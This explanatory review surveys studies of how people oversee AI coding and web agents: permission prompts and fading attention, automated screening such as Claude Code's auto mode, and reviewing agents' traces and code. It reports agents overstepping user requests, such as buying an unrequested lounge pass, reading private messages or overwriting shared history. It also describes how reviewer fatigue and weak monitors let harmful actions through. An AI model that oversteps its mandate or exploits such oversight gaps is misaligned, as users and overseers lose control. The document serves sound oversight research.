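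They also applied their rules to recordings of an older agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the agent took 8,761 actions, and the rules would have stopped it for approval 1,904 times. That is about 1.6 stops per run, compared with more than 7 if it had asked before every action. A much simpler rule, which asks before any action that changes something, would have stopped it 1,895 times, so sorting actions by reversibility did not reduce interruptions any further.

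The more elaborate rules did better in runs where an attacker had manipulated the agent. The researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 such runs. The elaborate rules would have made the agent stop and ask before that action in all 29, and the simple rule in 18. The difference of 11 arose because the elaborate rules treat visiting a web page as a possible way to leak data once the agent has read something private. The researchers worked from recordings, so they could tell where the agent would have asked but not whether a person would have refused.

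A check before an irreversible action also comes late. In the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through. By the time the agent is ready to pay, the wrong amount may look like an established fact, so the check has to show the evidence for that amount. In the credit card example, the screen showing the transfer should also show the bank's page with the £640 balance, the account the money will leave and the customer's original request.

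Some tasks, such as the sales forecast mentioned earlier, have no irreversible action at which to stop. For these, the findings of Zhou and colleagues support a check soon after the agent has shown how it understands the task, because intermediate checks saved the most time when the error came early.

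## Approving actions one by one: permission prompts and fading attention

A permission prompt before a dangerous action protects a user only if she refuses the action. The AI company Anthropic measured how often users of its coding agent, Claude Code, do so. Until recently, Claude Code asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the results and announces the end of that default for many users.

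### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and approved or refused its requests as they came up. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

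Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a detection rate of 13.6%. About 17% of testers who saw it early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a language model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), and this rate did not change as sessions got longer. The blocked commands included 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only 6 commands that auto mode allowed, so stopping every command that either objected to would have caught 943. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that the model missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

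The study has three strengths. Each tester encountered only one dangerous command, so nobody could learn to expect them. With this many testers, chance would move the overall figure by only about two percentage points. The error was also the kind that step-by-step review should catch most easily, because the wrong step was visible in the text of the prompt.

But the testers had no files of their own to lose. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that 82% of the 107 software practitioners they asked were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who noticed the dangerous command but approved it because "it's only a test machine" would count as having missed it. The 13.6% therefore probably understates how often developers would refuse such a command in their own projects, though nobody knows by how much.

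The article also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused. Someone who refused one prompt in seven at random would have matched their detection rate. Each tester contributed one answer, so the early and late figures come from different people. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who approve quickly, tiredness would not explain all of the decline.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these results. It was justifying its decision to default to auto mode, which lets its agent run longer without stopping. The company also set up the comparison, and its automated check is built to block clearly dangerous commands. By November 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

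The article also includes some evidence from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is limited because users choose their own mode and may keep manual approval for riskier work, and because a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

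### Why users reject 3% of prompts and 39% of plans

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts and 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex. They may well do so, but a rejection rate is not a detection rate. It depends on how many requests are bad and how often users refuse good ones:

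rejection rate = share bad × detection rate + share sound × false alarm rate

The 3% rejection rate in the usage data doesn't show whether users catch dangerous prompts. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous, users who reject every dangerous prompt and 2% of the safe ones reject about 3% overall, and so do users who approve every dangerous prompt and reject 3% of the safe ones.

The gap in rejection rates between prompts and plans could arise even if people examined both with equal care, because a plan contains many steps and one objection is enough to reject it. Someone who objects to each step 3% of the time would reject 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97<sup>16</sup>). Users may also reject a plan to ask for a change, even when nothing is wrong with it. Plans tend to arrive early, when users are fresh, and describe how to reach the users' own goals, which people understand better than a line of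 code. Frequent rejection does not show that people find the flaws, since participants in the 248-person experiment distrusted sound plans about as often as flawed ones.

People's settings and their own accounts are better evidence that they stop reading. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One practitioner complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

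Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes are almost as likely as other developers to approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one of these types without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do this (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). The paper's explanation is that heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but a difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents.

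### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users rely less on permission prompts and more on interrupting the agent while it works. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of work steps that users interrupted rose from about 5% to 9%.

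Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users who approve each action before it runs have little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The data fit this account, but they don't show that experienced users catch more errors. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Users also interrupted because the agent was slow, they already had enough help, or they wanted to do the next step themselves. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

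The change also affects which errors a person can stop. If she interrupts the agent during a long search for a bug, she loses a few minutes of its work. If it has already deleted a database, interrupting is too late, but a permission prompt would have let her refuse the deletion.

### Four explanations from older research

Psychologists studied people who watch for rare problems long before AI agents existed. In 1943 the British air force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. Mackworth had people watch a clock hand that moved in small, regular steps and report whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three half-hours. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *Revisiting the Concept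 of Vigilance* reports that even highly motivated people made mistakes on the clock test.

Unlike a double step, which lasts only a moment, a permission prompt stays on the screen until the user answers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for radiologists, who look at each image for as long as they choose. Their task is difficult because what they are looking for is so rare. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

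In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner used simulated X-ray images of luggage to test whether people miss targets more often when they are rare. When half of the images contained the target, people missed 7% of targets. When one image in 100 did, they missed 30%. Later studies summarised in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* found that untrained people can miss 40% or more of rare targets. Some misses can be errors in responding rather than in seeing, because people who nearly always give the same answer may get into the habit of giving it too quickly (*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*). In a 2026 experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues attributed most misses to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

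People also check a machine less when it has been working well, which researchers call complacency. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people operate a simplified flight simulator in which they steered, managed fuel and monitored an automatic system that watched the engine gauges and sometimes failed to correct a fault. People noticed 33% of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it alternated between high and low. Complacency disappeared when monitoring was their only task, so it seems to depend on competing work, which developers also have when they answer prompts in the middle of a project. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people caught more failures when the machine was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the job by hand.

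Habituation, the simplest of the four, means that people respond less to something they have seen many times. In 2015, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply the second time a warning appeared, and kept falling with further repeats. It fell more slowly when the warning's appearance changed each time.

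### What the Claude Code results can tell apart

Fading attention accounts for only a small part of what the testers missed. If they had kept refusing dangerous commands at the early rate, the overall refusal rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%. Even early in the session, five in six testers approved the dangerous command.

A vigilance decrement can't explain that starting point, because it develops during the session. The other three can, if testers brought habits and expectations from earlier work with similar tools. So can reasons unrelated to attention, such as not caring what happens on a test machine or not understanding the command. The last is common in practice. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026)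 examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and in 31 of them the user had approved a prompt that didn't reveal what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever is in the file. Anthropic describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous, so misunderstanding should have mattered less in its study.

All four mechanisms predict the decline from 17% to 5%. As a session went on, testers spent more time on the task, saw more prompts that looked alike and watched the agent propose more harmless commands, so the study can't say which of these made the difference. Further experiments could separate them to some extent:

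| Explanation | What to change for half of the testers |
|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Give them a break, but the same number of prompts |
| Rarity of dangerous commands | Plant dangerous commands more often |
| Complacency | Let the agent make some visible mistakes |
| Habituation | Vary the appearance of the prompts |

The second and third changes overlap, because an agent that often proposes dangerous commands also looks unreliable. Even if people paid attention again after seeing the agent fail, it would not be clear whether they did so because they trusted it less or because they expected more danger.

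The missing false alarm rate matters here too. *Beyond detection rate* applies signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how willing they are to give one answer. Suppose testers refused 3% of safe commands early in a session. If they refused only 0.5% later, the fall from 17% to 5% would mean, in the standard model, that they had become more willing to approve any command but could still recognise danger as well as before. If they still refused 3% of safe commands, they would hardly have been distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones by then. Higher stakes might help in the first case but would do less in the second.

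### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

The experiments so far concern minutes and hours, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the damage also builds up over months. They start from an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise the work, and the less prepared they are when the machine fails. A developer who mostly approves an agent's commands writes fewer herself, so she gradually loses the knowledge she needs to judge them.

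They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company treats approval as a sign of success when it trains its agents, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to present plans that are easy to skim. Users would then become even less critical, and the next round of training would use their approvals.

Much of the evidence for lasting harm comes from older kinds of automation, from other uses of AI such as essay writing, and from people's own reports. A stronger test would follow the same reviewers for months and measure their detection rate with planted errors. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent needs the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan that is already running. Counts of interruptions can't show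 whether the move from approving to interrupting is a sensible adaptation or the withdrawal that they fear.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh criticize companies that build agents for treating the user as the safety mechanism while giving her mostly ways to intervene, such as approval prompts and pause buttons. To use these well, she also needs to know what the agent tends to get wrong, see what it is doing and have real control over it. Without that, she takes the blame for failures she had little chance of preventing.

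During their fieldwork in a biology laboratory, an agent made an error that no permission prompt would have exposed. It had to calculate the average speed of each fruit fly in a video and then average those speeds across the group, but it used one fly to stand for all of them. The result happened to fall within the permitted margin, so the output looked right. A reviewer who was asked for permission to run the analysis would have had no reason to refuse, because it was safe to run even though its method was wrong.

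Passi and Singh want builders to decide where a pause is useful, rather than add more prompts everywhere. They also want employers to give the people who review agents enough time, training and authority to act.

### Asking less often

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a reviewer to approve every action can be less safe than asking about only a few. A reviewer will read each of five requests but, given 300, will have stopped reading by the time the dangerous one appears. Attackers could also wear reviewers down deliberately, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates such attacks.

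The only direct comparison of fewer prompts with more is less encouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of travel and errands. The agent took 18 actions, and 7 of them went beyond the user's request, such as reading her private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group had to allow or refuse every action. For a second group, a model let 8 of the required actions through and participants decided on the rest. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

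| Outcome | Asked about every action | Model selects | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

In the second group, 7 of the 10 prompts were about overreach, compared with 7 of 18 in the first, yet people did not refuse more of them. The third group did worst, mainly because its members chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved most of the agent's requests. Their "never" rules blocked some actions without a prompt, so the prompts they saw were a selected set. This selection explains only part of the result, because the 40% in the table includes the blocked actions.

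Yan's experiment doesn't refute the argument for fewer prompts, because a session of 18 actions is too short to produce the tiredness that fewer prompts should relieve. It does suggest that people won't refuse more often merely because they see fewer requests. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome.

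Yan's first group blocked 60% of overreaching actions, far more than the 13.6% blocked in Anthropic's study, and refused only about 6% of the required ones. The studies differed in several ways that could explain the gap. In Yan's study, unwanted actions were common, the sessions were short, and each prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount or recipient. It is impossible to tell which difference mattered most, but the plain-language descriptions are the easiest for a designer to copy.

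### Planting errors and forcing people to think

An organisation can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some, as Anthropic did. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes this for banks and similar firms. The system would show reviewers some materially wrong proposals and block those proposals from taking effect. It would also record how long reviewers take to approve proposals and how often they refuse them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that employers could misuse such records to judge staff.

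Planting errors is a better way to measure reviewers' attention than to restore it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group later tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Making people answer more slowly did not help, and neither did having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, raised the detection rate, but they also raised false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did no better than having each image screened twice.

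Even measuring one reviewer's detection rate takes many planted errors. If she catches 10 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be between 27% and 73%. A company could measure a team's overall rate with far fewer tests per person, but it would not learn which members need help.

Another proposal is to make people think before they approve, for instance by asking what assumption their approval rests on. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such questions at high-stakes moments. In the best evidence on agents' plans, the experiment with 214 people, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues found no clear benefit over doing no exercise. Slower answers didn't help in Wolfe's experiments, which suggests that a delay alone won't work. A question might help if it makes the user look up something specific, such as which account the money will leave, though a user who sees the same question 50 times a day can get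 used to that too.

### Letting software check first

Automated screening has the best detection figures, although most of them come from companies that sell it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the company's screening. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, skip it. For most others, a language model makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If the result is to block, the model reviews the action again, this time reasoning through the case. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval.

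In that version, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic wrote that the check did not replace careful human review of important systems, and that someone who really reads every prompt might be worse off with it.

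If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then at those rates the check would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous actions in every 10,000, along with 40 safe ones. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would see 48 requests instead of 10,000, and about one in six would be dangerous, which would largely remove the problem of rarity. The two dangerous actions that the check missed would go ahead without anyone seeing them.

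When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route by itself. This saves the user's attention, and a false alarm usually means only that the agent has to try again. The agent may also ask the user directly, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Software that checks only the text of a command can miss the same harm as a person who reads only the text. The command "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a project can define it to delete the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested six existing safeguards on tasks with harm hidden in this way, and at least 35% of the tasks ended in harm with each safeguard. Their own system first runs the command in an isolated copy of the environment and checks what has changed, which can't be done with a bank transfer. It reduced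 the figure to 8%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model instead identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a code change does not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The user knows what she meant, so asking her would provide information that the software lacks. Anthropic's testers could hardly have provided it, because the projects were not their own.

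## Checking the record of a finished web task: three studies of Magentic-UI

Many people want to leave an agent alone while it works and then judge the result from only its answer and its trace. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people find errors this way. They ran three studies, with 12 people each, using Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that asks for approval before irreversible actions. All the participants worked at a large technology firm and had used AI agents before, so they were probably better prepared than most users.

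### What the trace contains

Magentic-UI operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. While it works, one half of the screen lists its plan and every action in words, and the other half shows the browser. The software also takes screenshots at regular intervals, and the user can click an icon beside an action to see the matching screenshot. According to *Magentic-UI*, the software hides the actions of each completed plan step under a short summary so that they don't overwhelm the user. When the task is finished, the user gets an answer and can review the actions or ask follow-up questions. Microsoft's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* presents a successor with an updated interface, so the display in these studies is no longer the latest.

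Reviewers don't need most of a typical trace. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by other web agents and found that a reviewer needed only 297 of the 1,177 steps (25%) to check the answers. The rest were mostly scrolling, loading pages, abandoned searches and failed attempts. Users in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) complained that important milestones were hard to find in dense, uniform logs, and many didn't notice when a web agent made an error.

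### The price of an aquarium pass

In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had participants run three tasks at once, because people often do other things while an agent works. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, and planned four visits in a year.

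The calculation is simple once the agent has the right prices, but ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. If the estimate is $5 too high, the saving is $20 too high, because the older child visits four times. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer.

The agent also made choices that the request had left open. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI had asked about it and the other because they happened to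 be watching at the right moment. The researchers counted such default choices as errors only if a participant had asked for something else, so the ten answers were wrong even by a lenient standard.

The other two tasks went better. One of nine attempts to order a pizza failed, because the participant believed a log entry that listed three items in the basket when the browser showed two. Five of ten attempts to collect all the tuna appetizers from a recipe website were wrong, usually because the agent had not scrolled down to the examples in the appetizer section.

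Detection rates can't be calculated by subtracting these failure rates from 100%, because participants could change the plan and try again, and they did not have to give a verdict on each answer. Some also noticed a problem but did not act on it. One saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and thought that was good enough. Another saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and trusted it anyway. The estimated price is the clearest measure of who noticed an error, and three out of six did.

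### Flowchart, cited summary or list of requirements

The researchers then tried three shorter ways to present a trace:

- A flowchart showed the main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- A cited summary explained the answer in a paragraph, with a brief account of the process and links to screenshots.
- A list of requirements and assumptions began with the conditions that a correct answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked. Below these came choices that the agent had made without instructions, such as assuming that a family with a museum pass would bring no guests.

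The flowchart shows what the agent did, so it is the most process-based of the three. The list is outcome-based because it compares the answer with the request. The researchers wrote all the summaries by hand. Where the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, they ticked that requirement.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each design to judge three finished runs. Two of the three answers were wrong. Participants could judge an answer correct or incorrect, or say they had too little information, and they could always open the full trace.

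| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

This ranking is weak evidence about which design works best, because each design was tested with different questions. One of the wrong answers shown with the list named five gyms near a museum when only two qualified. One of those shown with the flowchart was a link to the wrong version of the dog genome, which may well be harder to check. The marking also differed, since "too little information" counted as a correct judgement for both wrong answers shown with the cited summary, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other designs. Even if the questions had been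 equally hard and every judgement independent, a gap as large as the one between 9 and 15 would arise by chance about one time in seven.

With the list, people also took about two minutes longer per task and consulted the original trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the cited summary. Some complained that the list was disconnected from the process and that they had to go back to the trace to understand it. This extra checking may explain part of the higher detection rate. In the code review experiment by Baum and colleagues, reviewing time was the best predictor of how many defects a person found.

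### How a reasonable process misleads

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps from the plan "seem logical", and another could imagine following a similar process. But agents often fail while following a sensible plan, so a sensible plan is weak evidence that the answer is right, although an absurd process would be a good reason to reject it. If half of all answers are right, and the process looks reasonable in 90% of runs with right answers and 80% of runs with wrong ones, then seeing a reasonable process should raise a reviewer's estimate that the answer is right from 50% to only 53%.

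A flowchart makes this problem worse because it leaves out how well the agent carried out each step. A box for checking the reviews of six hikes looks the same whether the agent read them properly or misread half of them.

Still, seeing the process can expose a missing step. One question asked for hikes that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant correctly rejected the answer because nothing in the process checked whether the people recommending the hikes had children.

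Screenshots can persuade reviewers as much as a sensible process can. Some participants accepted wrong answers because the screenshots seemed to support them, and several did not look at every screenshot when there was more than one.

Experiments on models' written reasoning suggest something similar. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who agreed with a model's verdict tended to miss flaws in its reasoning. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people who had been told that an AI system lacked a crucial fact still agreed with it 77% of the time without seeing its reasoning and over 81% of the time when they saw it. Their position was much like that of a family who know where they live when the agent doesn't.

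In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people AI answers to science and mathematics questions that most of them could not solve. Half of the answers were wrong, and each person saw one kind of explanation.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
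| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this for the one-sided argument, but seeing the full reasoning did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. People caught the most wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, but each figure in the last column comes from about 100 judgements, so a difference of seven percentage points could be chance. People were also poor judges of what helped them, as they judged 56% of the answers correctly when they rated the model's reasoning as helpful and 67% when they rated it as unhelpful.

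### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list of requirements and assumptions into the full trace. When a reviewer clicked a requirement, the interface scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted them. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant it was unknown whether it had, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted the requirement. The researchers again prepared the lists and highlights by hand.

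Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong, and all of them came from real runs with GPT-5, a 2025 model. Participants had about five minutes per answer, could search the web freely, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

The table's last column gives Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

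| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, all judgements | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
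| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

Participants did not find more errors with the new interface, but those who found one did so about 40 seconds faster. Going by the averages in the paper, they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface, but only because false alarms fell from two to none among the 24 right answers.

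The study had too few people to rule out either a useful improvement or a harmful effect. The interval for accuracy runs from a loss of roughly 12 percentage points to a gain of 22, and the interval for the time saved also includes zero. The 54% is uncertain too, since 13 out of 24 is compatible with a true rate from about 33% to 74%. An experiment would need about 140 wrong answers per interface, instead of 24, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 70%.

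The rise in misplaced confidence is the only effect in the table whose interval excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. The rise could still be a fluke, because it is based on 11 wrongly accepted answers per interface and is one of many comparisons.

If the effect is real, it matters because people could use their doubts to decide which answers to check again. With the ordinary trace, participants were 1.4 points more confident when they rightly accepted an answer than when they wrongly accepted one. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both cases.

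The green ticks may be part of the cause. They were based on the agent's own account, so when the agent mistakenly counted a requirement as met, the interface still showed a green tick. One participant said that the requirements and assumptions made sense and concluded from this that the results were correct.

Many participants also repeated the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several said they would not make this effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake, so they might catch fewer of the errors at home with either interface.

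Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern with a different design. Their HANSEL tool uses a language model to pick out the web pages that an agent's answer depends on, then shows them as working pages with the agent's filters and searches still in place. Fourteen people checked eight answers each, half with HANSEL and half with the full trace and links to sources. Among correctly completed tasks, they were clearly faster with HANSEL, averaging 130 seconds against 168 without it. When the agent was wrong, they supplied the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 4.8 without HANSEL to 6.1 with it on a seven-point scale. This second experiment makes the time saving seem more secure, but there is still no good evidence that either design helps people find more errors.

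### What a list of steps leaves out

A trace doesn't show the pages that the agent never opened, just as a plan doesn't show its missing steps, so a reviewer has nothing to question. In five of the ten different wrong answers that participants judged in the second and third studies, the agent had left out correct items or reported that nothing met the criteria. For example, it named one member of Apple's board when three fitted the description. It also reported that no film starring Isabelle Adjani met a set of conditions, although *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did. A reviewer can confirm that the agent reported every page in the trace accurately and still not know that the film exists.

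Every participant in the third study thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task, and four wanted a search engine to check for missing information. One said they could check individual facts but had to trust that the search was complete.

Sometimes the missing information never reaches the agent. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a search tool that reports "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 match, because it never returns more than 20. Anyone who compares the agent's answer with the trace will find that they agree, so the remedy is to correct the tool. When the researchers added the missing information to such messages, along with instructions for using it, unsupported claims fell by 62 to 92 percentage points.

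A trace also omits choices that the agent made by default. On the Seattle Aquarium's website, Washington residents have to tick a box to see their prices. The agent consistently assumed that the family lived elsewhere, and the trace has no step recording that it left the box unticked. The Seattle Children's Museum shows all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington. The user had not said where the family lived in either case.

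A list of assumptions can make that choice explicit. If it includes "assumes you do not live in Washington", the user can correct the mistake from what she knows about herself, without reading the trace. She doesn't have to think of the question first, which is the difficult part of finding an omission. A list can also show that the agent looked for the youth price and did not find it. One participant in the second study ranked the list first for this reason, since the other designs had presented results with unwarranted confidence.

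The evidence that stated assumptions help comes mostly from participants' comments. Six participants in the second study praised them, and two used them to find errors. In the third study, participants thought the assumptions would be more useful in daily life, presumably because they had no personal stake in the test questions. Three disagreed with some assumptions and would have changed them for their own tasks. Nobody tested the assumptions separately from the requirements, ticks and highlights, so they could be useful even though the interface as a whole did not raise the detection rate.

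If the agent writes the list, it may also miss some of its own assumptions. A reviewer may take a short list to mean that there are no others, although two participants suspected that a short list was incomplete.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight language models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, could do this job automatically. The test used 100 real programming sessions in which a user had objected to something an agent did. Each model saw the record up to that point and had to identify the decision that the user should have checked and find the evidence for it. Even with software that organised the record for them, no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures. An automatic list of assumptions would therefore probably miss many of the choices that users care about. The lists in the Magentic-UI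 studies, which people wrote by hand, are likely to be better than what a product could offer now.

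## Finding hidden defects in an agent's code

A reviewer can run an agent's code as well as read it. She can choose an input, work out the correct result and compare it with the program's output. This should make errors easier to find than in the trace of a web task, but only if she chooses an input for which the output is wrong. Many errors are silent defects, which produce no visible failure and pass the checks supplied with the task.

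In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find such defects. The 36 participants, who all had at least basic Python skills, were given six short programming tasks and a coding agent that wrote its code straight into the file. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and reopen the list of requirements. They could hand in a task only after the code passed automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. The researchers warned them in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

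Each participant had six tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, contained a silent defect in another, and visibly failed the checks in the third, where a comment pointed out the problem. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had done.

### A refund that the program ignores

In the billing task, the program had to add up what each member owed from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. A refund should reduce the total, and a cancelled charge should not count. The defective code ignored refunds as well as cancellations. With some made-up amounts, three tests would give these results:

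| Test | Correct total | Total from the defective code |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of £50 | £50 | £50 |
| A charge of £50 and a cancelled charge of £20 | £50 | £50 |
| A charge of £50 and a refund of £50 | £0 | £50 |

Only the last test is a diagnostic check for this defect, meaning that its result depends on whether the defect is there. The test with the cancelled charge checks a real requirement, but the defective code passes it.

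Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three dimensions of oversight:

- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked the work. Participants rated their confidence and their thoroughness from 1 to 5.
- Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check it, such as rereading the requirements, inspecting the code or running tests.
- Effective oversight is whether they find the defect and repair it.

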